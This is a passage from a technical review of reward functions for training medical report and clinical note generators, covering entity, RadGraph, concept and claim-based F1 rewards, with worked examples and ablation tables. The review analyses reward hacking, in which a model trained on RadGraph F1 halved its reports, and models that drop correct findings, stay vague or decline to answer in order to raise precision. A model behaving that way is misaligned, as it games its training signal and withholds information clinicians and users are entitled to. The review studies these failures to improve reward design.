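The next rewards compared the terms in the reports instead of a fixed list of conditions. An entity extractor marks the words that name a body part or an observation. Let $E_{\text{gen}}$ be the set of entities in the model's report and $E_{\text{ref}}$ the set in the reference. Then

$$P=\frac{|E_{\text{gen}}\cap E_{\text{ref}}|}{|E_{\text{gen}}|},\qquad R=\frac{|E_{\text{gen}}\cap E_{\text{ref}}|}{|E_{\text{ref}}|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\,|E_{\text{gen}}\cap E_{\text{ref}}|}{|E_{\text{gen}}|+|E_{\text{ref}}|}$$

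Precision $P$ is the share of entities in the model's output that also appear in the reference report, and recall $R$ is the share of entities in the reference report that also appear in the output. $F_1$ combines them as in VeriScore, except that the reference report determines what a full answer should contain.

Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced this reward, called fact_ENT, in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*. It compares words without considering negation. In one of their examples, the reference report states that there is no left pleural effusion, while the generated report describes one that has grown. "Pleural" and "effusion" count as matches because they appear in both reports.

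Their second reward, fact_ENTNLI, adds an entailment model. For each entity, it finds the sentence in the other report that is most similar to the one containing the entity. A matching entity no longer counts if the two sentences contradict each other. An entity with no exact match counts if the other report's sentence implies the sentence containing the entity. In the example, the contradiction removes the credit for "pleural" and "effusion".

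An entailment model trained on general medical text labelled only 53.3% of radiology sentence pairs correctly. Miura and colleagues therefore used simple rules to generate another 6,000 training pairs from radiology reports, which raised the model's accuracy to 77.8%. The rules labelled a pair as contradictory when one sentence negated the other, and as neutral when the sentences differed by an antonym or named different entities of the same types. A report that puts an effusion on the wrong side would therefore probably pass this check.

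The main result was that F1 on the five CheXbert conditions was 22.1 points higher than that of R2Gen, an earlier report generator. Little of this gain came from the entity reward:

| Model, tested on MIMIC-CXR | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | 41.2 | 29.8 | 34.6 |
| Miura and colleagues' network, without reinforcement learning | 48.9 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| With a BERTScore reward | 46.3 | 67.5 | 54.9 |
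| With BERTScore and fact_ENT | 46.3 | 73.2 | 56.7 |
| With BERTScore and fact_ENTNLI | 50.3 | 65.1 | 56.7 |

BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning, using a language model's representations of their words. The new network accounted for about 10 points of the gain and BERTScore for another 10, while the entity rewards added 1.8. Matching entities raised recall, while adding the entailment check raised precision but lowered recall. This is consistent with the check's purpose of stopping the model from reporting too much disease.

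The human evaluation did not test either entity reward. Two radiologists compared 100 reports from the model trained with BERTScore alone against R2Gen's and judged which were factually closer to the reference. They chose the new model's report in 36.5% of cases and R2Gen's in 12.0%, and saw no difference in 51.5%. Miura and colleagues evaluated their simplest model because radiologists' time was expensive, and they inferred only tentatively that their other models were better too. The result supports only the combination of the new network and BERTScore.

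### Presence, absence and relations

In *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022) included negation in the entity labels. They used RadGraph, a set of 500 chest X-ray reports in which radiologists had marked 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations between them. A model trained on these annotations labels each entity in a new report as anatomy or as an observation that is present, absent or uncertain. It also marks when one entity modifies another, when an observation is located at a body part, and when one observation suggests another.

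From this they constructed three rewards, each an F1 score on a different set. For the phrase "small left pleural effusion", the sets contain entries such as these:

| Reward | What must match | Entry for "left" |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | The word and its label | left, anatomy |
| Entities with a relation flag | Also whether a relation starts from the word | left, anatomy, 1 |
| Full relations | Also the type of relation and the word it points to | left, anatomy, modifies "pleural" |

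The first reward catches a false claim that a condition is present, since "pneumothorax, absent" and "pneumothorax, present" are different entries. Full relations can catch errors that the first two rewards miss. Suppose a reference describes an opacity in the left lung and a right pleural effusion, and the model swaps the sides. Both reports contain the same six entities with the same labels and flags, so the first two rewards give a perfect score. With full relations, the entries for "left" and "right" no longer match, and the score falls to 0.67.

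But even full relations can miss a swap. If the reference describes a small left pleural effusion and a large right one, and the model reverses their sizes, the entries stay the same because they don't record which size belongs to which side. In both reports, "small" and "large" modify "effusion", and "left" and "right" modify "pleural".

Delbrouck and colleagues started from a small network that scored 44.8 on CheXbert F1. Training on entities raised this to 59.4, and adding the relation flag raised it to 62.2, but training on full relations, the strictest reward, raised it only to 51.4. On the full-relation measure, the model trained on full relations scored slightly higher than the one trained with the flag (23.8 against 23.5). Delbrouck and colleagues suggest that the full reward was too restrictive. Only 20.4% of the relations generated by the model trained on it matched the reference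 exactly, so most received no credit, even when partly correct. With the flag, 38.7% of relations received credit.

None of the three rewards could be used alone, because a list of medical terms can score well without forming sentences. Delbrouck and colleagues therefore gave equal weight to the RadGraph reward and BERTScore, and a small weight to imitating the reference text. They report no model trained on BERTScore alone, so the effect of RadGraph is hard to isolate. Miura and colleagues' models started from almost the same CheXbert score and used the same weights, but reached only 56.7. This suggests that RadGraph entities made a better reward than plain entity matches, although the networks also differed.

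Training with the flagged reward made the reports longer: their median length was 25% below that of the radiologists' reports before reinforcement learning and 7% below afterward. Two radiologists compared reports on up to 100 scans and on average preferred those from the model trained with the flagged reward to those from the model trained with fact_ENTNLI, though not consistently.

The model still did not learn to express uncertainty, although RadGraph has a label for it. It reproduced 3% of the words marked as uncertain in the reference before reinforcement learning, and none with the flagged reward. In about 30% of cases it stated the finding as definitely present or absent, and it left out the rest.

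These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks were tiny by current standards (Delbrouck and colleagues' had 25.8 million parameters). But the measures are still used: *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) evaluates its reports with F1 scores on condition labels and on RadGraph entities and relations.

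Chen, Varma and colleagues extended the RadGraph score to CT and MRI, including scans outside the chest, though only one radiologist checked the extracted entities, and did so informally. With the same type of summarising model, the score was 43.0 on chest X-rays but 15.9 on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The abdominal summaries may have been worse, but the extractor, trained only on chest X-rays, may also have missed correct entities.

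### Matching medical concepts

Exact matching penalises synonyms, such as when the reference reports "bilateral" effusions and the model writes "left and right". In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, Tanna and Jindal (2026) avoid this problem for many terms by comparing codes from the Unified Medical Language System, a large medical vocabulary. "Heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI" share one code, while the blood thinners heparin and warfarin have different codes. The reward is the F1 score between the codes in the model's answer and those in a reference answer.

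The reward scores answers to medical examination questions, where the reference may be only the name of a drug. If the reference is heparin and the model names only heparin, its answer scores 1. If the model also explains the choice and mentions three other medical concepts, precision falls to 0.25 and the F1 score to 0.4, even if the explanation is correct.

Extraction errors add noise to the reward. On a labelled sample of clinical text, 78% of the codes the program assigned were right, and it found 67% of those it should have found. If a correct answer were worded differently from the reference, and the program independently missed a third of the concepts in each text, the answer would score only about 0.67 on average, even without any wrong codes.

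The F1 formula also doesn't account for negation, so "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" count as a match. Tanna and Jindal point out that an answer can score well by naming the right entities in a nonsensical order. They therefore give the concept score a weight of 0.3, with 0.6 for a language model's judgement and 0.1 for avoiding repetition.

A reward can count clinical terms without checking whether the report's statements about them are correct. *DobicVLM* (2026) describes its reward for chest X-ray reports as clinically grounded. The reward gives a weight of 0.30 to the share of terms from an anatomical checklist that the report names, 0.35 to the report's headings and length, and 0.35 to the ROUGE-L score of the impression. A report could therefore earn 65% of the maximum by using the right format and naming every structure on the list, whatever it said about them.

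### One report scored several ways

Suppose the radiologist's report reads "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." and an extractor marks five entities in it: "small", "left", "pleural", "effusion" and "pneumothorax". The table scores six possible outputs. The second column counts the CheXpert labels on which the output and the report agree, treating unmentioned conditions as absent.

| Output | Labels that agree (of 14) | F1 on entity words | F1 on RadGraph entities |
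|---|---|---|---|
| Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small **right** pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | 14 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Small pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | 14 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Small left pleural effusion. **Pneumothorax.** | 13 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| No pneumothorax. | 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. **Healed right rib fractures.** | 13 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

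The label score is perfect even when the side is wrong, because no label records the side. The entity scores fall only to 0.80, because four of the five entities still match. Scoring full relations would also give 0.80, since only the entry for "left" changes.

A report that leaves out the side scores 0.89, which is better than the 0.80 for naming the wrong side. But a model that guessed the side at random would score 1.00 half the time and 0.80 the other half, for an average of 0.90. The reward therefore slightly favours guessing over an accurate but less specific report.

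Entity scores differ most clearly from sentence verdicts when a report omits findings. If a report says only "No pneumothorax" and this is true, an average of sentence verdicts would give it the maximum score. Its entity precision is also 1, but its recall is only 0.2 because it contains one of the five reference entities, so its F1 score is 0.33. The label score drops by only two labels, "pleural effusion" and "no finding", and an empty report would score the same.

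A sentence verifier checks "no pneumothorax" as a whole, but an entity reward accounts for the negation only if the extractor records it. If it doesn't, the fourth output scores 1.00 despite reporting a pneumothorax that isn't there. RadGraph records negation, which lowers the score to 0.80, the same as for the output with the wrong side. Writing "large" instead of "small" would also give 0.80. A false report of pneumothorax could lead to unnecessary treatment, while a misjudged size might change nothing. None of the overlap scores described here reflects this difference, because they all weight entities equally. A developer could give dangerous errors larger weights, but would have to decide how much worse each one is.

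Suppose the fractures in the last output are visible on the X-ray but the radiologist didn't mention them. The model has added four correct entities that the reference lacks, so its precision falls to 5/9 and its F1 score to 0.71. This true addition lowers the score more than putting the effusion on the wrong side does. A verifier with access to the image could accept the extra sentence, but an entity reward only compares the output with the reference.

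References are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Xie, Schenck and colleagues (2023) note in *Faithful AI in Medicine* that expert-written summaries can omit important points from their source. Sloan and colleagues cite a discrepancy rate of 3–5% in radiology reports. If the reference report contains a radiologist's mistake, the reward favours a model that repeats it.

A reference can also contain information that is missing from the model's input. Radiologists often compare a scan with earlier ones and write that an effusion has increased. Miura and colleagues' model received only the current images, so it could not make such comparisons. RadGraph nevertheless treats "increased" as an observation, so a model that guesses it correctly is rewarded for a statement that its input doesn't support. One remedy is to edit the references, as in CXR-PRO, which Sloan and colleagues describe as a version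 of MIMIC-CXR whose creators removed mentions of earlier scans.

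## What training on clinical rewards has shown

Rewarding overlap with a radiologist's report is useful only if it leads a model to write better reports. Testing this requires changing the reward while keeping everything else the same. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* with RadVLM, an 8-billion-parameter model that describes the findings on a single chest X-ray. They fine-tuned it on more than a million image–text pairs, then used GRPO to train four versions of the fine-tuned model, each with a different reward.

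### Four rewards on one model

Two of the rewards, GLEU and BERTScore, measure how similar two texts are in wording or meaning and have no medical component. The third, RadGraph F1, measures the overlap of clinical entities and relations. The fourth, RadCliQ, combines RadGraph F1, BERTScore and the similarity of CheXbert labels, and earlier research found that it matches expert judgments better than any of its parts does. The table gives the results on MIMIC-CXR, with the measure used as the reward in bold.

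| Reward | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | CheXbert F1, pooled | CheXbert F1, averaged over conditions | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 53.3 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 29.9 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 32.7 | **0.86** | 171 |
| BERTScore | 29.0 | **61.6** | 56.5 | 35.1 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
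| RadGraph F1 | 22.8 | 48.8 | 34.1 | 18.4 | **20.1** | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |
| GLEU | 29.8 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |

None of the rewards included GREEN, in which a language model identifies matched findings and clinically significant errors, so it is the best outside check in this comparison. Training on RadCliQ gave the best result on four of the seven quality measures and raised GREEN by 3.6 points. The reports also became 17% shorter, which makes the GREEN gain more convincing because GREEN tends to favour longer reports. Gundersen and colleagues suggest that length may explain part of the slightly higher GREEN scores from training on BERTScore and GLEU.

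The two wording rewards did almost as well as RadCliQ on the clinical measures, although they contain no clinical labels or entities. Compared with BERTScore, RadCliQ scored 0.5 points higher on pooled CheXbert F1 and 1.9 higher on RadGraph F1, both of which share a tool with the RadCliQ reward. It scored 0.4 points lower on GREEN and 1.7 lower on the CheXbert average that gives rare conditions the same weight as common ones. Zhang et al. and Miura et al. had also found, with much smaller networks, that most of the improvement came from rewarding similarity to the reference text. The clinical parts of a reward may still help, but their advantage here is small and depends on the measure.

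Measures that overlap with the reward can also make a model look better than it is. Gundersen and colleagues applied the same RadCliQ training to Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model that they had not fine-tuned on chest X-rays. Qwen3-VL then did better than RadVLM had done before reinforcement learning, both on RadGraph F1 (22.5 against 19.0) and on RadCliQ (1.05 against 1.14, where lower is better). But it did worse on GREEN (25.8 against 29.1) and on averaged CheXbert F1 (22.3 against 30.5). Ratings by radiologists could show which of these comparisons to believe, but the main results include none.

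### Why one reward halved the reports

Gundersen and colleagues found that training on RadGraph F1 improved only RadGraph F1, by 1.1 points, and cut the average report from 207 characters to 93. They call this a strong sign of reward hacking. The model may have optimised its reward more than this small gain suggests, because they trained it on the strict version of the score, which compares full relations, but reported a looser version.

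The training algorithm alone can't explain the short reports, since GRPO with BERTScore or GLEU as the reward left the length almost unchanged. The model must have dropped many correct findings as well as false ones, because pooled CheXbert F1 fell by 15 points and GREEN by almost 6. Deleting only false findings would have raised precision without lowering recall.

This is surprising because F1 penalises omissions. Suppose a report has $g$ entries, the reference has $r$, and $m$ of them match, so that $F_1 = 2m/(g+r)$. Adding an entry that has a probability $p$ of matching raises the expected score when

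$$\frac{2(m+p)}{g+r+1} > \frac{2m}{g+r}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

When the F1 score is 0.2, adding an entry raises the expected score if the entry has more than a 10% chance of matching. An F1 reward therefore encourages a model to guess, unless most of its guesses are very unlikely to match.

Strict matching could reward a model for leaving out findings. Suppose the reference and the model's usual report each have ten entries. Four of the model's entries come from stock phrases such as "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax", and each has a 70% chance of matching. The other six describe particular findings, and each has a 10% chance under strict matching. The full report then has an expected F1 of 0.34, while a report with only the stock phrases has 0.40. If looser matching raised the chance for each finding to 35%, the full report would score 0.49, and deleting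 the findings would lower the score.

This explanation fits the large drop in averaged CheXbert F1, from 30.5 to 18.4, because a report made of stock phrases would miss rare conditions. It also fits Delbrouck and colleagues' view that the strict reward was too restrictive, though their model still improved when they combined that reward with other terms. Training on RadCliQ, which combines RadGraph F1 with other terms, did not halve the length of the reports. The cause could be the strict matching, the lack of other reward terms, or both. Training on the looser version alone would help show which, but Gundersen and colleagues did not report doing so.

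### Joining disease labels with a language model's score

Using several reward terms is supposed to prevent a model from exploiting any one of them. Zhao, Xia and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation*, combined two rewards in their KERM system. The disease-level reward, weighted 0.6, is the F1 score between the CheXpert labels of the generated report and those of the reference. The other reward, weighted 0.4, is a rating from 0 to 1 by GPT-3.5.

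KERM's second reward is a single score for the whole response by the definitions used here, although its developers call it "sentence-level". They prompt GPT-3.5 to rate how consistent two whole reports are in meaning and writing style. KERM also retrieves relevant statements from a collection of 100,000 medical facts before it writes. It starts from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which was already an old model by 2026.

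| Version, tested on MIMIC-CXR | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.296 | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| Both rewards, no retrieval | 0.322 | 0.253 | 0.282 |
| Retrieval and the GPT-3.5 reward | 0.359 | 0.280 | 0.315 |
| Retrieval and the disease-label reward | 0.363 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| Retrieval and both rewards | 0.394 | 0.436 | 0.415 |

The first two rows isolate the joint effect of the rewards. The F1 gain between them is probably overstated, because the starting model's precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.21 by the formula that fits the other rows. The third and fourth rows compare the two rewards directly, and there is almost no difference. Even on a metric computed with CheXpert, training on CheXpert labels gave no clear advantage over a general rating of similarity. (The paper's discussion credits the GPT-3.5 rating with the larger clinical gain, but the table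 gives the disease labels a lead of 0.002.)

Combining the rewards raised F1 by another ten points, nearly all through recall. This could mean that the two rewards complement each other, for example if one discourages a shortcut that the other permits. But Zhao, Xia and Li report one figure for each version with no margin of error, and the improvement is hard to explain when each reward alone led to the same result. CheXpert supplied both the reward and the clinical metric, and the study has no clinician ratings, so it provides only weak evidence that KERM's reports contain fewer false statements.

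### Found, missed and invented findings

A label reward gives the same score to an effusion on the left and an effusion on the right. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation with Evidence-aware Rewards*, tried to correct this by comparing the parts of the image that the generated report and the radiologist's report refer to. Their method, ESC-RL, gives the X-ray and each report to a frozen vision–language model, which produces a map for each disease with high values where the image relates to the report's description.

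CheXbert sorts the diseases into three groups, and ESC-RL then applies a different penalty to each group. In the table, $G$ is the map from the generated report, $R$ is the map from the reference, and the sums and averages run over the points of the image.

| Group | Reference | Generated report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Present | Present | $1-\dfrac{2\sum GR}{\sum G^2+\sum R^2}$ |
| Missed | Present | Not mentioned | Average of $(G-R)^2$ |
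| Invented | Not mentioned | Present | Average of $G^2$ |

Suppose a map has only two points, one for each lung, and the reference describes a left effusion, so $R=(1,0)$. If the model also reports a left effusion and its map is $(1,0)$, the penalty is 0. If it reports a right effusion and its map is $(0,1)$, the maps don't overlap and the penalty is 1. An effusion that the reference doesn't mention would incur a penalty of 0.5. This can catch a wrong side that the labels miss, provided the vision–language model places the finding where the report does. (The published formula for missed findings has a minus sign, which would reward a larger difference. This is presumably a misprint, since the text describes the opposite aim.)

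More seriously, the grouping omits the direct contradictions that a sentence verifier would detect most easily. Zhou and colleagues exclude labels of "negative" and "uncertain" for simplicity, so an invented finding counts only if the reference doesn't mention the disease at all. If the radiologist wrote "No pneumothorax" and the model reports a pneumothorax, the error belongs to none of the three groups and receives no map penalty. The same happens when the model explicitly denies a disease that the radiologist reported.

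On MIMIC-CXR, GREEN rose from 0.344 for the starting model to 0.394 for the complete system, and RadGraph F1 rose from 0.279 to 0.304. The effect on CheXbert F1 is unclear because one table lists the starting model's score as 0.592 and another lists it as 0.514, although the other seven measures are identical. The complete system scored 0.608, a gain of either 1.6 or 9.4 points.

The ablations remove entire modules. The map penalties alone raised GREEN by 1.4 points, a conventional report-level reward raised it by 0.5, and a module that filters the model's findings (described below) raised it by 1.2. Zhou and colleagues didn't remove the penalties for found, missed and invented findings one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. GREEN fell below the starting model's score when they used the same formula for found and missed findings, to 0.335 with the squared difference and 0.327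 with the overlap formula. The benefit therefore depends heavily on which formulas are used.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as labellers because CheXbert both classifies the diseases for the reward and computes one of the metrics. They also changed the labeller for the metric, so the new label scores can't show whether the overlap inflated the original result. GREEN is a better test because it doesn't use these labels. It reached 0.391 with GPT-5 and 0.374 with Gemini, so the improvement doesn't depend on CheXbert. But a GREEN score is a language model's judgement, and Zhou and colleagues had no clinicians rate the reports.

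### Separate rewards for the report and the diagnosis

ESC-RL makes the reward more detailed. *HERO* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes how training assigns the reward to different parts of the output. The model writes its findings as free text, then lists the status of 14 conditions. In ordinary GRPO, both parts would share one advantage, so mistakes in the list could make accurate text less likely.

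HERO uses nine reward terms to calculate separate advantages for the text and the list of diagnoses. Four terms measure text quality and count only toward the text's reward. Two measure whether the listed diagnoses are correct and count only toward the list's reward. The other three measure agreement between the text and the list, support for the diagnoses, and valid formatting. These count toward both rewards, but with less weight for the text. The usual GRPO calculation then converts each reward into an advantage.

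Two further steps adjust the size of the update. HERO gives more weight to rare words and to the names of diseases than to common words such as "the". The weights average 1 over each response, so this changes which words training affects most without changing the total weight. HERO then multiplies the whole update by a number between 0 and 1:

$$\phi = \sigma\big(\gamma(C-\delta)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $C$ is a score from −1 to 1 for how well the text and the reference labels support the diagnoses, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set the slope and threshold. With $\gamma=5$ and $\delta=0$, a response with $C=0.8$ keeps 98% of its update, while one with $C=-0.4$ keeps 12%. This reduces the risk of reinforcing an unsupported diagnosis that happened to earn a good reward. But the same factor applies to negative advantages, so training also discourages the worst responses less.

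Zhao and colleagues added these steps one at a time to ordinary GRPO. The support score in the last column is the average of $C$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Training | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | Pooled CheXbert F1 | Support score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.317 | 0.483 | 0.558 | 0.690 |
| Separate advantages | 0.348 | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.718 |
| Separate advantages and word weights | 0.343 | 0.518 | 0.569 | 0.724 |
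| Complete HERO | 0.354 | 0.498 | 0.574 | 0.773 |
| Complete HERO without the gate | 0.298 | 0.461 | 0.561 | 0.734 |

Separating the advantages, the only change between the first two rows, improved all four measures. The gate's effect is harder to determine. The versions in the third and fifth rows both use separate advantages and word weights without the gate, yet they differ by 4.5 points on RadGraph F1 and 5.7 on GREEN. The fifth version keeps the support score as a reward term, and the third may not. If it does not, rewarding support without the gate was harmful. If the two versions were the same, the difference is random variation between runs and is larger than most of the effects in the table. Removing the gate also improved RadCliQ, from 1.178 to 1.036, although Zhao and colleagues list this change among the losses.

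The support score was part of the reward, so its rise shows only that training improved a score it was optimizing. CheXbert both produced the diagnosis labels that the model learned from and graded the free text. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that training could amplify CheXbert's mistakes, and their main comparisons are all automatic.

Their study also includes an independent test of ESC-RL, with all methods scored the same way. ESC-RL reached 0.520 on pooled CheXbert F1 and 0.484 on GREEN, almost the same as a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary supervised training (0.519 and 0.482). They seem to have rebuilt ESC-RL to fit their two-part format, so this may not be a fair test of the original system, but it does suggest that the published gains don't transfer easily to another setup.

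### Clinical notes checked against a conversation

Scoring a generated report against a radiologist's report penalises true findings that the radiologist left out. Notes of a medical visit avoid this problem if a verifier checks them against the conversation. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to turn conversations between doctors and patients into structured notes, using GPT-4o as the judge.

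GPT-4o first extracts atomic claims from each conversation, and the training program stores them. During training, the model writes three notes for a conversation, and GPT-4o extracts the claims from each note. Precision is the share of a note's claims that the conversation supports, and recall is the share of the conversation's claims that the note contains. The reward is ten times their F1 score. It is a component-level reward, but it has no localisation because GRPO applies it to the whole note.

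| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test conversations from the training collection** | | | |
| Before training | 0.844 | 0.646 | 0.732 |
| Three rounds of training | 0.899 | 0.692 | 0.782 |
| Two rounds with gating | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.780 |
| **ACI-Bench, not used in training** | | | |
| Before training | 0.886 | 0.652 | 0.753 |
| Three rounds of training | 0.908 | 0.697 | 0.788 |
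| Two rounds with gating | 0.896 | 0.696 | 0.782 |

On the first collection, the share of unsupported claims fell from about 16% to 10%. The notes also covered more of the conversation, though they still left out about 30% of the extracted claims. On ACI-Bench, precision improved less than half as much, while recall improved by about the same amount. The main weakness is that the same tool and judge supplied both the reward and the scores, so part of the improvement could reflect writing that suits GPT-4o.

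With gating, a note with an F1 score below 0.6 gets a reward of zero. Suppose three notes score 0.58, 0.62 and 0.70. Without gating, their rewards are 5.8, 6.2 and 7.0, and subtracting the mean gives advantages of about −0.5, −0.1 and +0.7. With gating, the first reward drops to 0 and the advantages become −4.4, +1.8 and +2.6. The middle note goes from slightly discouraged to encouraged, and all the updates become much larger because this version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

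Jhaveri and colleagues report that gating reached the same quality one round sooner. The larger updates in such groups could alone have that effect. They also don't report results for a model trained for two rounds without gating, which might already have been as good.

As a separate check, GPT-5 compared notes the model wrote for the ACI-Bench conversations before and after training. It more often preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity, and it counted fewer omissions and hallucinations in them. For factuality, it preferred each model's notes about equally often, although the paper's abstract claims a preference for the trained model there too. GPT-5 was not used in the reward, but it is a language model from the same company as GPT-4o, and its judgement can't replace a clinician's.

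### Fewer omissions or fewer false findings

These systems' developers present them mainly as ways to reduce hallucinations or improve factual grounding. Precision and recall describe the results in more detail. The measures in the table differ between studies, so only changes within a row are comparable.

| System | Compared with | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KERM's two rewards, without retrieval | Starting model | 29.6 → 32.2 | 16.3 → 25.3 |
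| ESC-RL | Starting model | 62.8 → 63.2 | 61.3 → 62.5 |
| HERO | Supervised Qwen model | 57.4 → 59.0 | 41.5 → 61.1 |
| Claim rewards for clinical notes | Starting model | 84.4 → 89.9 | 64.6 → 69.2 |

In all three radiology systems, recall rose more than precision, most clearly in HERO. HERO's precision is the share of listed diagnoses that both its text and the reference support, and its recall is the share of the reference's positive findings that appear in both the text and the list. The model found many more of the radiologist's findings, but 51.0% of the findings its text raised as present or possible were not positive in the reference, compared with 51.6% for the supervised model. Some of these may be real findings that the radiologist didn't mention. Even so, the evidence that HERO reduces omissions is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces hallucinations.

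Liu and colleagues' early label reward raised precision but lowered recall, because it favoured reporting a finding only when its probability was above 50%. Rewarding F1 lowers this threshold to half the model's current F1 score, so a model scoring 0.5 gains by reporting any finding with more than a 25% chance of matching the reference.

A developer can move this threshold by using the general form of the score, $F_\beta$, where $\beta$ sets how much recall counts relative to precision:

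$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,m}{\beta^2 r+g},\qquad \text{adding an entry pays when}\quad p>\frac{F_\beta}{1+\beta^2}$$

At a score of 0.5, the threshold is 10% when $\beta=2$ and 40% when $\beta=0.5$. A hospital could choose $\beta=2$ if it wanted draft reports to list every possible finding for a radiologist to check, or $\beta=0.5$ if it worried more about false alarms. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest adjusting their claim rewards to clinicians' preferences in a similar way, but they report results only for the balanced score.

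Precision also discourages padding, but only if the padding adds new entries. If a score counts each medical concept once, repeating a correct concept does not lower the score. This may be why Tanna and Jindal added a separate repetition penalty to their concept-code reward.

### Checking findings after generation

A developer can also use a verifier without using it to train the model. The model writes several reports, the verifier checks their statements, and a program selects the best report or combines the statements that pass. The model can't learn to exploit the verifier this way, but each scan requires more computation.

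ESC-RL includes such a step alongside its rewards. The model writes four candidate reports, and a small classifier judges the description of each disease in each candidate. GPT-5 then merges the descriptions that pass into one report. GPT-5's rewriting contributed little to accuracy, since leaving it out lowered GREEN only from 0.394 to 0.393. The external models together add about 1.1 seconds per report.

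Combining several reports can recover omissions, but it also collects errors. If four reports are independent, a real finding with a 40% chance of appearing in each has an 87% chance of appearing in at least one, and an invented finding with a 10% chance in each has a 34% chance. The result therefore depends on how well the verifier separates real findings from invented ones. The verifier also can't restore a finding that all four reports omit, and four reports by one model are likely to share many mistakes.

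It is unclear from the published description how ESC-RL's classifier does this for a new patient. Its inputs are the model's and the radiologist's descriptions of the same disease. A new scan has no radiologist's report, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain what the classifier uses instead.

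## Why rewarding accuracy can make answers short and vague

A model can raise the share of its claims that are correct by making fewer claims. Training on RadGraph F1 halved the length of one model's radiology reports, and Qwen2.5-7B answered fewer requests for biographies after RLFH. Whether this makes the output worse depends on what the model leaves out.

Suppose a model's usual answer contains 12 correct claims and 8 false ones. Training could change it in several ways:

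| Change | Correct claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Drops only the false claims | 12 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Keeps only the three safest claims | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Keeps those three and adds nine truisms | 12 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Declines to answer | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

Dropping only the false claims shortens the answer justifiably, because the reader loses nothing true. The last three changes make the answer bland because they also remove correct information or replace it with statements that could hardly be wrong. Two of the bland answers have the same precision as the answer that drops only the false claims.

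### Measuring blandness

The most direct sign that answers are becoming bland is a drop in detail, meaning the number of correct claims in an answer. Length is a poor measure of detail because, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out, invented claims also make an answer longer.

Detail still includes true but useless statements, such as "NVIDIA is a company". The studies discussed below don't count these separately. Researchers infer that answers contain them when the number of correct claims rises but judges find the answers less useful.

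Judging a refusal requires knowing what the model would otherwise have written. The refusal is needless if the model would have answered correctly and justified if it would have invented something. Both kinds lower the share of questions answered, so that measure can't distinguish them.

Judged usefulness usually means a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's. The judge is mostly another language model, and it can prefer answers with more errors. Chen and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B, its counterpart without long reasoning. QwQ's answers won 68.0% of comparisons, although their precision was 38.3% and Qwen2.5's was 51.4%. A win rate therefore needs to be read together with precision and detail.

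### When a claim is worth including

Some of these changes follow directly from the formula for the reward. Suppose a claim is true with probability $p$, and the reward adds 1 for a true claim and subtracts $c$ for a false one. Including the claim changes the expected reward by $p-c(1-p)$, which is positive when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a false claim lowers the reward as much as a true one raises it, the model should include every claim that is more likely true than false. If a false claim lowers the reward nine times as much, the model should include only claims that are more than 90% likely to be true. Over many samples, training makes the model more likely to include a claim if doing so tends to raise the reward, without the model calculating these values.

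When the reward is average precision, whether adding a claim raises the expected score depends on the other claims in the answer. If an answer has $n$ claims with an average probability $m$ of being true, adding a claim with probability $p$ of being true changes the expected precision from $m$ to $(nm+p)/(n+1)$. This is an improvement only when $p>m$, and a claim with $p<m$ lowers the expected score. A model can therefore maximize expected precision by keeping only the claim most likely to be true.

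Suppose a user asks who runs NVIDIA, and the model could make five claims. It gives a 99% probability that NVIDIA designs graphics processors, 95% that Jensen Huang is the chief executive, 90% that he co-founded the company, 70% that it was founded in 1993, and 40% that it was founded in California. The table adds these claims in order, assuming the probabilities are accurate.

| Claims included | Expected precision | Expected sum, $c=1$ | Expected sum, $c=9$ |
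|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.99** | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.88 | **1.40** |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2.68 | **1.40** |
| 4 | 0.89 | **3.08** | −0.60 |
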